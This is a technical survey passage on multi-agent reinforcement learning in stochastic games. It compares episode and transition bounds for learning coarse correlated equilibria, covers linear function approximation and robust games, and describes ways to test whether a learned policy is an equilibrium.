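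The upper and lower bounds roughly match, though Yorulmaz and colleagues leave the exact complexity open. The hardness result applies only to sparse CCEs. With a shared seed, players can still learn a CCE of a discounted game in polynomial time by truncating episodes.

### Opponents who do not run the algorithm

The algorithms of Erez and colleagues and of Yorulmaz and colleagues are guaranteed to keep regret low only if everyone runs them, because the proofs require all players to change their policies slowly. In the two-step example with ten million episodes and a common constant of 1, a player's action probabilities at the first step change by at most 0.0012 in total from one episode to the next. An opponent running a different algorithm could switch entirely from one action to another between episodes, and the regret bound would then no longer hold for any player.

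No algorithm can remove this limit entirely, as the earlier construction by Liu, Wang and Jin showed. Tian and colleagues (2021) also studied arbitrary opponents in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, and Erez and colleagues summarise the lower bound on regret from the two papers as

min( √(2^H T), T ),

up to constants. For H = 40, the average regret takes about 110 trillion episodes to reach 0.1. Unlike the PPAD results, this barrier remains even with unlimited computing time.

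Learners can do better if their opponents reveal their policies after each episode. Foster and colleagues discuss DORIS, an algorithm by Zhan, Lee and Yang that has low regret in this setting even against hostile opponents. Its regret bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies it is compared with, so the number of episodes it needs grows with the logarithm itself. In the game with five states, twenty steps and three actions per player, that logarithm is about 110 for deterministic Markov policies but more than 2 × 10^22 for deterministic policies that use the history. DORIS must also store a weight for every policy, so it is impractical even for Markov policies.

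## Working out how many episodes are needed

Some bounds count whole episodes and others count single transitions, meaning one action by each player and the state that follows, so comparing the algorithms requires putting their bounds on the same scale. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) gives another algorithm, Q-FTRL, for players who have a simulator. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. ∏A_i is the number of joint actions, and ΣA_i is the total number of actions summed over the players.

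| Method | Data | Output policy | Bound | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Episodes | Any | H³SA/ε² | Episodes |
| V-learning | Episodes | Uses a shared seed and the history | H⁵SA/ε² | Episodes |
| Policy replay | Episodes | Markov | H⁶S²A/ε² | Episodes |
| SPoCMAR | Episodes | Markov | H¹⁰S³A/ε³ | Episodes |
| Whole-game model | Episodes | Markov | H⁴S²∏A_i/ε² | Episodes |
| Lower bound | Simulator | Any | H⁴SA/ε² | Transitions |
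| Q-FTRL | Simulator | Markov | H⁴SΣA_i/ε² | Transitions |
| Whole-game model | Simulator | Markov | H⁴S∏A_i/ε² | Transitions |

### Converting between scales and units

The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, so an episode's total lies between 0 and H. Other authors rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. An error of ε then becomes ε′ = ε/H, and V-learning's bound becomes H³SA/ε′². The number of episodes stays the same because only the units have changed. With H = 10, for example, an error of 1 on the original scale is 0.1 on the new one.

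The lower bound is also divided by H², so V-learning's bound is still H² times larger. SPoCMAR's bound depends on 1/ε³, so it is divided by H³ and becomes H⁷S³A/ε′³.

An episode contains H transitions, so V-learning needs on the order of H⁶SA/ε² transitions. This is the figure to compare with Q-FTRL's bound, which counts transitions and scales as H⁴. Using V-learning's H⁵ episode bound instead would understate the gap by a factor of H.

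Papers also count states differently. Erez and colleagues count a state separately for each step at which it can occur, so their S replaces HS. In that notation, V-learning's bound is H⁴SA/ε² episodes.

### A lower bound from passive players

Suppose only player 1's actions affect the rewards or the next state. Then the other players can't gain by deviating, so the CCE gap is the amount by which player 1 falls short of its best policy. An algorithm that learns a CCE in every stochastic game must therefore solve every single-player problem, so it needs at least as many episodes as the hardest single-player problem.

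Mao and Başar apply this argument to two-player games by giving one player a single action. Li and colleagues let the passive players have any number of actions, all with the same effect. They also give one passive player the negative of player 1's reward, so their bound holds even for zero-sum games.

A single-player example shows where H³SA/ε² comes from. The player starts in a lobby and can leave at any step in roughly the first half of the episode. After leaving, it walks down a short branching corridor to one of about S rooms and presses one of A buttons. A lamp then lights up with probability 1/2 + 4ε/H for one combination of departure time, room and button, and with probability 1/2 for all others. If the lamp lights up, the player earns 1 at every step in the second half of the episode. The one combination is therefore worth 2ε more than any other, so a policy within ε of the best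 must choose it at least half the time.

There are on the order of HSA combinations, and each episode tests only one. Telling the special combination from an ordinary one takes on the order of H²/ε² tests, just as it takes many tosses to detect a slightly biased coin. The player doesn't know which combination is special, so it has to test a large share of them that many times. This takes on the order of HSA · H²/ε² = H³SA/ε² episodes.

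A simulator doesn't remove the barrier. Li and colleagues' lower bound of H⁴SA/ε² transitions is the number contained in H³SA/ε² episodes.

The argument does not account for any extra episodes needed to learn alongside players whose behaviour keeps changing, because it assumes the other players have no influence. If those extra episodes are unavoidable, the true minimum is higher than H³SA/ε², and V-learning's episode count is closer to that minimum than the table suggests.

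### Two extra factors of H

Jin and colleagues trace one of V-learning's two extra factors of H to its learning rate, which gives recent visits more weight.

The other factor comes from overestimating the randomness in an episode. V-learning's bonus allows the value of the next state to vary over a range of about H at every step. If H = 10, that value lies between 0 and 10 and can have a variance of up to 25, so the bonus allows for a total of 250 over ten steps. But the episode's total reward also lies between 0 and 10, so its variance is at most 25. Under a fixed Markov policy, the variances contributed by the separate steps add up to the variance of the total reward, so they average at most 2.5 per step, a tenth of what the bonus allows for.

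A bonus based on the observed variance could use this fact, but only together with the tighter regret bound that Jin and colleagues suggest.

A single learner can avoid both factors. Jin and colleagues report that value iteration with an estimated model needs only H³SA/ε² episodes. This method weights all observations equally, whereas Q-learning uses the same learning rate as V-learning and needs H times as many episodes. But with many players, estimating a model makes the number of episodes depend on the number of joint actions again.

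Chen and colleagues say that, even with one learner, it is an important open question whether a model-free method can be statistically optimal in every regime while keeping its memory advantage.

The gap for V-learning still appears to be open in late 2026. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games*, from March 2026, gives a bound that scales with the fifth power of H and lists tighter bounds as future work. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, from November, also gives fifth-power bounds for both CCE and correlated equilibrium.

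### States, actions, players and accuracy

V-learning's bound matches the lower bound in S, A and ε up to logarithmic factors, and it depends on the number of players only through a logarithm.

The bounds for methods that produce a Markov policy from episodes have at least one more factor of S. With a simulator, the bounds for both Q-FTRL and the whole-game method are linear in S. Chen and colleagues' guarantee for the whole-game method covers only errors up to √H, which is about 3.2 when H = 10, whereas Q-FTRL's guarantee covers errors up to H.

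For a correlated equilibrium, the best upper bounds for V-learning grow with A², while the lower bound grows only with A. The November 2026 paper doesn't improve on this, even though its players see an aggregate of the others' actions. With ten steps and ten actions per player, the upper bound is 1,000 times the lower bound for a correlated equilibrium and 100 times for a CCE.

### A budget for ten players

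Take ten players with ten actions each, ten states and ten steps, so that H = S = A = m = 10. The maximum return is 10, and there are ten billion joint actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

| Method | Episodes for ε = 1 | Episodes for ε = 0.1 | Time for ε = 1 at 1,000 episodes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 10⁵ | 10⁷ | 100 seconds |
| V-learning | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | Under 3 hours |
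| Policy replay | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 12 days |
| SPoCMAR | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ | 3,200 years |
| Whole-game model | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 320,000 years |

For an error of ε = 0.1, V-learning takes about 12 days at the same speed. SPoCMAR's advantage over the whole-game method shrinks from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10, because SPoCMAR's bound grows as 1/ε³. At ε = 0.01, the formulas for these two methods both give 10²⁰ episodes.

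The missing factors can change these figures considerably. For a failure probability of 1%, the logarithm in V-learning's theorem is about 33, which raises 10 million episodes to about 330 million before counting the unknown constant. The lower bound falls instead. In the lobby example with ε = 1, about 500 combinations need only about six tests each, which reduces the estimate from 100,000 episodes to roughly 3,000.

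### What a simulator saves

Q-FTRL learns the last step first and works backwards, as SPoCMAR does. With a simulator, the players don't have to find a way to reach each state before they can practise there. At each step h, every player i repeats the following for K rounds:

1. For each state and each of its own actions, player i requests one transition. It fixes its own action, and the other players' actions come from their current policies.
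2. It adds the observed reward to the estimated value of the next state, and uses the result to update a weighted average for that state and action.
3. It gives actions with higher averages more probability, using follow-the-regularised-leader.

After K rounds, the players combine their policies from all the rounds into a weighted mixture, which is the joint policy for step h. Each player also calculates the value of every state, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and uses the result in step h − 1.

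In the budget example, one round at one step takes S · ΣA_i = 1,000 transitions. Trying every joint action once in every state would take 100 billion. Each player samples each of their own actions only against what their opponents currently do, which is enough to evaluate the player's deviations.

Li and colleagues prove that on the order of H³/ε² rounds per step are enough. For ε = 1, that is 1,000 rounds per step, or ten million transitions in total, as many as a million episodes contain. V-learning needs 100 million transitions, and the lower bound is one million. For ε = 0.1, all three transition counts are 100 times larger.

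Q-FTRL avoids both of V-learning's extra factors of H. The values for step h + 1 are final before learning at step h begins, so the players have no outdated estimates to discount. With their learning rate, K rounds are equivalent to about K/log K equally weighted rounds, compared with K/H in V-learning.

The second saving comes from a new regret bound for follow-the-regularised-leader. Its main term depends on how much the losses differ between a player's actions, whereas earlier bounds depended on the size of the losses. If two equally likely actions have losses of 0.80 and 0.82, the average squared loss is about 0.66, but the variance is only 0.0001. Li and colleagues use the same kind of variance in the bonus, so the total over an episode stays within the limit described above.

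Q-FTRL outputs a Markov policy, and its guarantee holds from every starting state. Policy replay also outputs a Markov policy, but its formula gives 10¹⁰ transitions for ε = 1, a thousand times as many as Q-FTRL's.

The logarithms can reverse the comparison with V-learning. Li and colleagues' theorem contains the fourth power of a logarithm. With a failure probability of 1%, this factor is about a million in the budget example, compared with a logarithmic factor of 33 for V-learning. With logarithms included but constants left out, the bounds are about 10¹³ transitions for Q-FTRL and 3 × 10⁹ for V-learning. The proven advantage of Q-FTRL therefore applies to long horizons, and the theorems don't show that it needs less data in small games.

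### The number of players with a simulator

Q-FTRL's bound contains the sum of the players' numbers of actions, while the lower bound contains only the largest. If each of the m players has ten actions, the bounds differ by a factor of m. Q-FTRL is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors when the number of players is fixed, but Chen and colleagues leave open whether it can be improved to match the lower bound for any number of players.

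The sum appears because each player has to request its own transitions. When player 1 tests an action, it fixes that action in advance, so the other players can't use the result as a sample of player 1's normal behaviour.

Wang avoids this in an algorithm for robust games, where players prepare for the worst case. In each round, all players draw actions from their current policies and learn from the same simulator output. As in V-learning, each player sees only the payoff of the action it took, so learning takes more rounds. But because all players learn from every round, the only action count in the bound is that of the player with the most actions.

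An ordinary game is the special case with no uncertainty about the transition probabilities, and Wang's bound for it is H⁹SA/ε⁴ transitions. For ε = 1 in the budget example, this is 10¹¹, or 10,000 times Q-FTRL's figure. If every player has the same number of actions, Wang's bound is smaller than Q-FTRL's only when there are more than H⁵/ε² players, which is 100,000 in this example.

Many of these samples are needed because of the robust setting. The worst-case value isn't a simple average over next states, so a single next state can't provide an unbiased estimate of it. Wang's algorithm therefore draws a batch of next states in every round, and the batch size is of order H⁴/ε² when there is no uncertainty. In an ordinary game, a single next state is enough, so running the same procedure without batches would reduce the bound to H⁵SA/ε² transitions, which is smaller than Q-FTRL's when there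 are more than H players. If all players have the same number of actions, the unresolved gap would then be at most a factor of min(H, m).

### Faster rates with exact feedback

The error in Yorulmaz and Basar's method is of order log T/T after T updates, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε updates, up to logarithmic factors. Every bound in the first table grows at least as fast as 1/ε². The results don't conflict, because Yorulmaz and Basar's updates use exact answers from an oracle instead of data from episodes.

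In the lobby example, this oracle would reveal the special button in the first round. Learners who see only episodes need many presses to detect the same small difference in probability. Estimating the oracle's answers with an error proportional to ε would take them on the order of 1/ε² samples. If they did this with fresh data for each of the 1/ε updates, they would need on the order of 1/ε³ samples in total, which is more than V-learning needs.

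Exact feedback allows faster learning because the other players are predictable. If they change their policies slowly, the payoffs in one round will be close to those in the previous round, and a learner can prepare for them. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, use this idea in one-shot games. Their algorithm uses each action's advantage in the previous round to adjust the weight it gives that action. When all n players use it, each player's total regret stays below

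96√n · (2 + log d),

however long they play, where d is the largest number of actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Two other 2026 algorithms also keep regret bounded, but with limits of order n²¹ log⁴ d and n³ log² d.

With ten players and ten actions each, the bound is about 1,300, so it guarantees an error of 0.1 after about 13,000 rounds. Hedge, a standard low-regret method with regret of order √(T log d), needs about 230 rounds if we ignore its constant. The new bound requires fewer rounds than Hedge only for errors below about 0.002. The faster rate is therefore useful for computing very accurate equilibria of known games, but it doesn't reduce the number of episodes players need to learn an unknown game.

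### Computation and memory

In the budget example with ε = 1, V-learning's ten million episodes take on the order of 10¹⁰ elementary operations across all players, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The whole-game controller solves 100 linear programs, each with ten billion unknowns, before every episode.

Storing V-learning's training record is more of a burden. Jin and colleagues give the total storage as HSK · ΣA_i numbers, enough for every player to save its action probabilities for every state and step after each episode. In the example, this is 10¹¹ numbers, or 800 gigabytes at eight bytes per number.

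Most of these entries are copies, because a player visits only one state at each step and so changes at most H of its HS sets of probabilities during an episode. If the players save only the sets they use, they need to store HK · ΣA_i numbers, plus a list of the states they visited. The total falls to 80 gigabytes, or 8 gigabytes per player. For an error of 0.1, it rises to 8 terabytes.

A player can save more memory by storing only the action it took and the loss it observed at each step. These two numbers determine the bandit's update, so the player can recalculate any past probabilities by repeating the earlier updates for that state and step. With ten actions, this reduces the record to a fifth of its size, but playing the output policy takes more computation. Saving the probabilities occasionally would shorten the recalculation.

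A Markov policy stored as a table of joint-action probabilities needs HS · ∏A_i numbers, regardless of the error ε. With ten players, the table takes up 8 terabytes, which is a hundred times the size of V-learning's record for ε = 1 and the same size as its record for ε = 0.1. With seven or fewer players, the table is smaller than the record even for ε = 1.

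## Games with too many states to tabulate

A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 (about 10^172) potential states. If a state is a camera image or includes a continuous quantity such as a price, there may be infinitely many. A bound proportional to S is useless for games this large. Players hardly ever see the same state twice, so in V-learning almost every state they reach still has its initial value estimate and equal action probabilities.

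A better algorithm for tables wouldn't help, because the lower bound is also proportional to S. If the states have nothing in common, players can learn about each one only by visiting it. They need an assumption that lets them predict values in unvisited states from data about visited ones. Function approximation provides such an assumption by replacing the table of values with a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters.

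### Separate features for each player

Two 2023 papers gave the first guarantees of this kind that don't grow exponentially with the number of players: Cui, Zhang and Du's *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* and Wang, Liu, Bai and Jin's *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*. In both, player i has a known feature map φ_i, which turns a state and one of the player's own actions into a list of d numbers. The assumption is that for every step h, every function V of the next state with values between 0 and H, and every allowed policy π_{−i} of the other players, some parameter vector θ satisfies

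E[ r_{i,h}(s, a_i, a_{−i}) + V(s′) ] = φ_i(s, a_i) · θ for every state s and action a_i.

The expectation averages over the other players' actions, drawn from π_{−i}, and over the next state s′. The vector θ may depend on h, V and π_{−i}, but not on s or a_i. Once a player has estimated the d entries of θ, it can calculate a value for any state, including one it has never seen.

Cui and colleagues give congestion games as an example. Suppose drivers choose routes through a network of 20 roads. A driver's reward is the sum of the rewards from the roads on the route, and each road's reward depends on how many drivers use it. The driver needs one feature per road, equal to 1 if the road is on the route and 0 otherwise, and θ lists each road's expected reward. When the other drivers change their routes, θ changes but the features remain valid. The driver estimates only 20 numbers, even though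 20 roads could allow up to a million routes.

That is a one-shot game, but features can also link states. If players can sort the states into 50 groups, with the same rewards and transitions for every state in a group, each player needs one feature for each combination of a group and one of their own actions. With ten actions per player, d is 500, however many states there are.

The features may also be slightly wrong. Cui and colleagues show that if the states within a group differ by a total of at most ν over an episode, the output is an (ε + 4Hν)-approximate CCE. With H = 10 steps and ν = 0.01, the extra error is up to 0.4, and running more episodes can't remove it.

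### Which policies of the others the assumption covers

In the grouping example, the other players must also treat all states in a group alike. If a rival gave way in one state and fought in another from the same group, player i's values would differ between the two states even though its features were the same in both.

Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that an assumption covering every policy would exclude most large games. If two policies of the other players differ only in state s*, and the difference changes the chance of moving to some next state, the two corresponding vectors θ must give the same prediction everywhere except in s*. This is possible only if some feature vector at s* is not a linear combination of the feature vectors of other states. With d features, at most d states can have this property for each player, so in a game with m players that satisfies the assumption, actions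 can affect the transitions in at most dm states. For d = 500 and ten players, that is 5,000 states.

Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore make the assumption only for *linear argmax* policies, under which each player j takes the action with the highest φ_j(s, a_j) · w for some fixed vector w. The assumption then also holds for averages of these policies, because expected values average in the same way. Cui and colleagues need the assumption for the product policies that their algorithm tries during training. Those policies are generally more complicated and depend on the low-regret method the players use, so the assumption is harder to check in advance.

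### Why features of joint actions bring the exponential cost back

Earlier linear methods used features of the state and the joint action. With 50 groups and ten players who have ten actions each, they need 50 · 10^10 = 500 billion features instead of 500. An episode provides data on only one feature at each step, so trying each once takes at least 500 billion episodes, or 16 years at a thousand episodes per second. A much smaller set of joint features can work, but only in games where joint actions have special structure.

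Player i can use just 500 features because it needs only the average value of each of its own actions, given how the other players currently play.

### Reusing policies instead of data

These averages change with the others' policies. For example, rewards recorded by a driver on a crowded road would distort the driver's estimate after the other drivers moved elsewhere. Both algorithms therefore use policy replay to collect fresh data.

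In Cui and colleagues' algorithm, the players learn the last step first and work backwards. To update player i's policy at step h:

1. The players draw an old policy from their collection and follow it until step h. There, player i still follows the old policy, while the others use their current ones. The players repeat this until they have a large batch of data.
2. Player i uses least squares to find the θ for which φ_i · θ best fits the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state.
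3. It adds a bonus of β · √(φ_iᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ_i), where β is a constant and Σ is the sum of φ_i φ_iᵀ over the batch, plus λ times the identity matrix for a small constant λ.
4. It feeds the estimated values of all its actions into a low-regret method, which determines its next policy.

The bonus is large for combinations of features that the batch rarely contains. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the bonus after n visits to a pair is β/√(n + λ), much like the bonus in a table. The assumption has to hold for every function V because value estimates that include the bonuses are no longer linear in the features.

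V-learning's bandits can't be used here, because each learns from repeated visits to a single state. Cui and colleagues note that the existence of a suitable bandit method for linear features is largely an open problem. Their algorithm avoids the problem because one fitted θ gives values for all actions in all states. The players also don't have to store a policy for every state, since they can calculate a state's policy from past fits when they reach it.

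The players have different features, so a policy may provide new information to one of them and not to the others. They therefore exchange a few bits whenever one of them needs to update the collection, which happens on the order of mHd times in total. Cui and colleagues also give a version without communication, but it needs more episodes.

### The rates

Both algorithms output a Markov CCE, and neither bound contains the number of states:

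| Work | Episodes, up to logarithms |
|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | m⁴H¹⁰d⁴/ε⁴ |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | m²H⁶d⁴A⁵/ε² |

The first bound contains 1/ε⁴ because the players make on the order of 1/ε² updates and collect on the order of 1/ε² episodes for each update. Wang, Liu and colleagues use a low-regret method that doesn't need a large batch for every update. They also retrain the policies only when the data have grown substantially, for instance doubled. But player i acts uniformly at random at the step it is learning, which makes their bound depend on A, whereas A appears only in a logarithm in the first bound.

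For ten players with ten actions each, ten steps, 20 features and an error of 1, the first bound is 1.6 × 10^19 episodes and the second is 1.6 × 10^18. At a thousand episodes per second, even the second would take about 50 million years. With at least 16 actions per player, the first bound is smaller than the second. V-learning's bound is a million episodes per state, so in the ten-action game it exceeds 1.6 × 10^18 only if there are more than 1.6 trillion states.

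When the groups are exact, the players don't need linear features. They could treat the 50 groups as states and run V-learning, for which the formula gives 50 million episodes, compared with 6 × 10^23 from Wang, Liu and colleagues' formula with d = 500. Linear features are worth the extra episodes only when they capture similarities that a manageable number of groups can't.

Later work has improved on these rates. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* credits Dai and colleagues (2024) with the best possible dependence on the number of actions. *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (2024) improves the bound for players with "local access" to a simulator, meaning they can return to states they have already visited.

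### Beyond linear features

For nonlinear value functions, Wang, Liu and colleagues offer a weaker equilibrium, in which no player gains more than ε by switching to another policy from a chosen class. The number of episodes needed grows as H⁶/ε⁴ times measures of how complex the players' function and policy classes are. The result covers games in which a continuous state follows linear equations, which their first algorithm probably can't handle. A player may still gain a lot by switching to a policy outside the class. They construct a game and a joint policy from which no player gains by switching to a Markov policy, but some player could gain at least H/4 by switching to one that uses the history.

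Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent RL*, look for a general condition under which players can learn from few episodes. In each episode k, the players have a hypothesis f_k, which is either a candidate value function or a candidate model of the transitions. They use it to predict a player's value under a joint policy π_k. The *multi-agent decoupling coefficient* is the smallest number D ≥ 1 such that, for every player, every sequence of hypotheses and policies, and every μ > 0,

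total prediction error ≤ (total training error)/μ + μD + 6DH.

The prediction error is the predicted value minus the true one. The training error measures how badly each hypothesis fits the situations that earlier policies produced. If the total training error is B, the best choice of μ bounds the total prediction error by 2√(BD) + 6DH. When B grows in proportion to the number of episodes K, the average prediction error shrinks as 1/√K. A small coefficient means hypotheses that fit past data can't keep overestimating the value of new policies.

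*A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) proves that an earlier version of the coefficient is at most 2dH(2 + ln(2HT)) in two-player zero-sum games with d linear features, played over T episodes of H steps. With 100 features, ten steps and a million episodes, this bound is about 38,000.

For every player and every joint policy without shared randomness, Xiong and colleagues' algorithm searches for a hypothesis that combines a high value with a good fit to the data. It then computes an equilibrium of a one-shot game in which each action is a complete policy and the payoffs are these values.

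The second step may be intractable. In a two-player game with ten states, ten steps and two actions per player, each player has 2^100 deterministic Markov policies, so the payoff table has 2^200 entries, and each entry requires its own search. Xiong and colleagues assume an oracle that computes the equilibrium. The players could limit themselves to a short list of policies, but the guarantee would then cover only deviations within that list. The value functions also take the joint action as an input, so without further structure the number of parameters again grows exponentially with the number of players.

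### Deep networks

Neither these guarantees nor the extensions from 2025 and 2026 cover deep networks trained by gradient descent. The linear proofs require features that are fixed before training, while a deep network changes its features as it learns. The proofs also require the best possible fit to the data, which least squares finds exactly but gradient descent may not find. The exploration bonus comes from the matrix Σ, which measures uncertainty correctly only for a linear formula with fixed features.

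The hypothesis class in the general results can be a neural network, but the results assume that the players can solve the optimisation problems and that the class has low complexity. Xiong and colleagues do not show that either assumption holds for deep networks.

Cui and colleagues note that Independent PPO, in which each player trains its own network by gradient steps on its policy, works surprisingly well in practice. They present their linear model as a first step towards explaining why.

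### Games in which others matter only through an aggregate

In the aggregative games mentioned earlier, the other players' actions affect a player's reward only through a summary, such as their total. If ten households each decide whether to run an appliance, each household's reward in a given state depends on its own choice and on how many of the other nine run theirs. Its reward table therefore has 20 entries per state instead of 1,024. The transitions may still depend on the full joint action.

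*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* gives a bound of order SAT⁵/ε² episodes for a horizon of T, which is no better than V-learning's bound for general games. V-learning never estimates the rewards of joint actions, so a smaller reward table doesn't reduce the number of episodes it needs. The players also still need a list of states.

The algorithm's new feature is that players set the length of each learning stage according to how much the aggregate fluctuates, but the published rule has a flaw. The first stage at a state lasts T visits, and the next lasts λ(T + 1) visits, rounded down, where λ is at most 1. The result is T again unless λ is exactly 1, which happens only when the fluctuations reach a preset maximum. Until then, the stages don't grow and the bonus doesn't shrink. Fixing λ at 1 solves this problem, but stage lengths then no longer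 adapt to the fluctuations.

### Games whose dynamics may differ from those in training

A robust stochastic game allows the environment in which players act to differ from the one in which they trained. Player i's value is its expected reward under the worst transition probabilities within a distance σ_i of those in training. With the usual distance, total variation, σ_i = 0.1 means that an adversary can move up to 10% of the probability to other next states. In a robust CCE, no player can raise this worst-case value by deviating.

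Zheng and Lin (2025) prove in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* that players can't learn such an equilibrium from ordinary episodes without a further assumption. They construct a pair of two-player games such that every algorithm has an expected regret of order σHK after K episodes in at least one of them, so the average regret per episode doesn't shrink as K grows.

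The worst case in a robust game may involve states that never occur in training. Suppose that in such a state, one of two actions earns 1 at every remaining step and the other earns nothing. Players in an ordinary game can ignore a state they never reach, but in a robust game the adversary can send them there with probability σ. If σ = 0.1 and 20 steps remain, a wrong guess lowers expected reward by 2, and players can't learn from training which action is right.

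Zheng and Lin avoid this by assuming that there is always a state worth nothing to any player, such as a permanent "fail" state. The adversary then does the most damage by sending players to that state, whose value they already know. For example, if the next state is worth 10 or 4 with equal probability, an adversary with σ = 0.1 moves 0.1 of probability from the better state to the fail state, and the expected value drops from 7 to 6. The players can calculate this lower value from ordinary training data.

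With this assumption and a further condition on the features, Zheng and Lin prove a regret bound of order dH · min(H, 1/σ) · √K, where σ is the smallest of the players' σ_i. Because their features describe joint actions, d can be very large. With ten players, ten actions each, ten tabulated states, ten steps and σ = 0.5, d is 10^11, and the bound gives an average regret of 1 after about 4 × 10^24 episodes.

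In 2026, Gai and Shi's *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* replaced these with separate features for each player. The adversary in their model changes the next-state distribution after it has been averaged over the other players' actions, so each player doesn't have to consider every joint action. With a simulator, the players need on the order of H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples. When they learn from episodes, their regret is of order dAH²√K, which works out to 10^10 episodes in the same example.

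Gai and Shi require that players can run episodes under altered dynamics, including an approximation of the worst case, but they don't need a fail state. These episodes get around the impossibility result by giving the players data that ordinary training lacks. Gai and Shi's linear assumption must also hold for every joint policy, and Wang, Liu and colleagues showed that this condition leaves at most dm states where actions affect the transitions. The guarantee therefore extends to very large state spaces only if actions affect the transitions in a small number of states.

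## Testing whether the learned policy is an equilibrium

The theorems bound the number of episodes needed in the worst case, up to constants. They don't show whether a particular run succeeded or whether the program behind it is correct. Checking this requires measuring the CCE gap of the output policy. It is easy to measure what a player earns by obeying the policy, by playing it many times, but hard to measure the most the player could earn by deviating, because there are so many possible deviations.

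### When the game is known

In a one-shot game with known payoffs, a researcher can try every fixed action for every player. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) does this for Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. It reports CCEDist, the sum of the players' gains from deviating, with negative gains counted as zero. CCEDist can be much larger than the CCE gap. For example, if each of ten players could gain 0.05, CCEDist would be 0.5 and the CCE gap would be 0.05. With three or more players, the paper averages the opponents' play jointly rather than player by player.

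In a known stochastic game, backward induction finds the best deviation exactly if the output policy is Markov. For V-learning's output policy, we can instead compute an upper bound on the value of any deviation, using a method suggested by the equilibrium proof. We replay the training record from the first episode to the last and update a value for every state and step as V-learning does, but with exact expected rewards, no bonuses, and the best fixed action in place of the player's own. A second pass, without maximising over actions, gives the player's value from following the policy. The difference between the two values may overstate the gain from deviating, because the calculation assumes the deviator learns after each step which past episode the others have just replayed.

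### Comparing the optimistic estimate with the return

When the game is unknown, the players can use the value estimates from training. As the equilibrium proof showed, the average of the starting state's estimates over all K episodes is, with high probability, at least the value of every deviation from the output policy. Jin and colleagues use this fact only in their proof, but it also gives a test:

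1. During training, each player adds up its estimates for the starting state, one per episode, and divides the total by K at the end.
2. After training, the players run the output policy for n episodes with a shared seed, and each player averages its own returns.
3. Each player subtracts its average return from its average estimate and adds the sampling error. The largest result is an upper bound on the CCE gap.

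For example, a player with an average estimate of 6.8 and an average return of 6.1, measured to within 0.1, can gain at most 0.8 by deviating.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of evaluation episodes. For m players to measure returns between 0 and H to within ε, all at once and with a failure probability of at most δ, it is enough to have

n = H² / (2ε²) · ln(2m/δ).

With H = 10, m = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 5,000 · ln 400, or about 30,000 episodes. All ten players can use the same episodes. This is far fewer than the billion training episodes that V-learning's formula gives for the same error.

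The weak point is the estimate. Take H = A = 10, a logarithmic factor of 10 and a constant of 1. After 100,000 visits to a state, the exploration bonus is

√(H³ · A · 10 / 100,000) = √(100,000 / 100,000) = 1.

A bonus of at least 1 at each of ten steps keeps every estimate at its cap. At the last step, the estimate is the average reward plus the bonus, which the cap limits to 1. One step earlier, it is the average reward plus the bonus plus 1 for the next state, which the cap limits to 2, and so on back to the first step, where the estimate is 10, the highest possible return. The test then shows only that a player who earns 6 can't gain more than 4, which is true of any joint policy.

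The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. For the bonuses to add up to 1 over the episode, the players must visit each state ten million times at each step, and for 0.1 they must visit it a billion times. These figures are too low, because the regret bound that Jin and colleagues prove for their bandit algorithm has a constant of 10, and a bonus large enough to cover it requires 100 times as many visits. With equal constants, the larger bonus of Mao and Başar requires ten times as many visits again when H = 10.

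A large estimate therefore doesn't show that any player can gain by deviating, but a small one is strong evidence of an equilibrium if the bonus is as large as the proof requires. Programmers often reduce the bonus to speed up learning, and the estimate is then no longer a proven upper bound.

The players can tighten the test by starting the replay from the last episode, K, instead of a random one. The proof's bound holds for each episode number separately, so the final estimate bounds the deviations from this new policy. If the bonuses shrink as 1/√k, their average over training is about twice their final value, so the change roughly halves their contribution. The players then have to measure the new policy's return and use that policy afterwards.

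### Training a deviator

A second approach is to search for a profitable deviation. All players except one follow the output policy with a shared seed, and the remaining player learns against them without seeing the seed. Since the others' policy is fixed, the deviator faces a single-player problem and can use any reinforcement learning method. The test must be repeated for each player.

If the deviator earns more than it would by obeying, the policy isn't an exact equilibrium, regardless of how the deviator found its plan. The comparison needs fresh episodes, because a plan may have looked best during training only by luck. Measuring ten deviators' returns and the ten returns from obeying, each to within 0.1, takes about 33,000 episodes per policy combination, or 370,000 in total. A measured gain of 0.5 then shows the true gap is at least 0.3.

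Finding no gain proves much less, since a better learner might find one. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the available gain a learned deviator can miss. They trained deviators against fixed opponents in two-player zero-sum games where the largest possible gain was known. In Leduc poker, a small card game, a deviator that stored its values in a table found 99.6% of the gain against a random player, while one that used a neural network found 86%.

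In a much larger poker game, the network-based deviator found 99% of the gain against a random player but only 69% against a player who always calls. An older method with a hand-written poker rule found 65% against the random player and 99% against the caller. Training several kinds of deviator and using the largest gain therefore makes sense. These opponents all had large weaknesses, but a policy that is nearly an equilibrium leaves only small gains, which are harder to detect among random returns.

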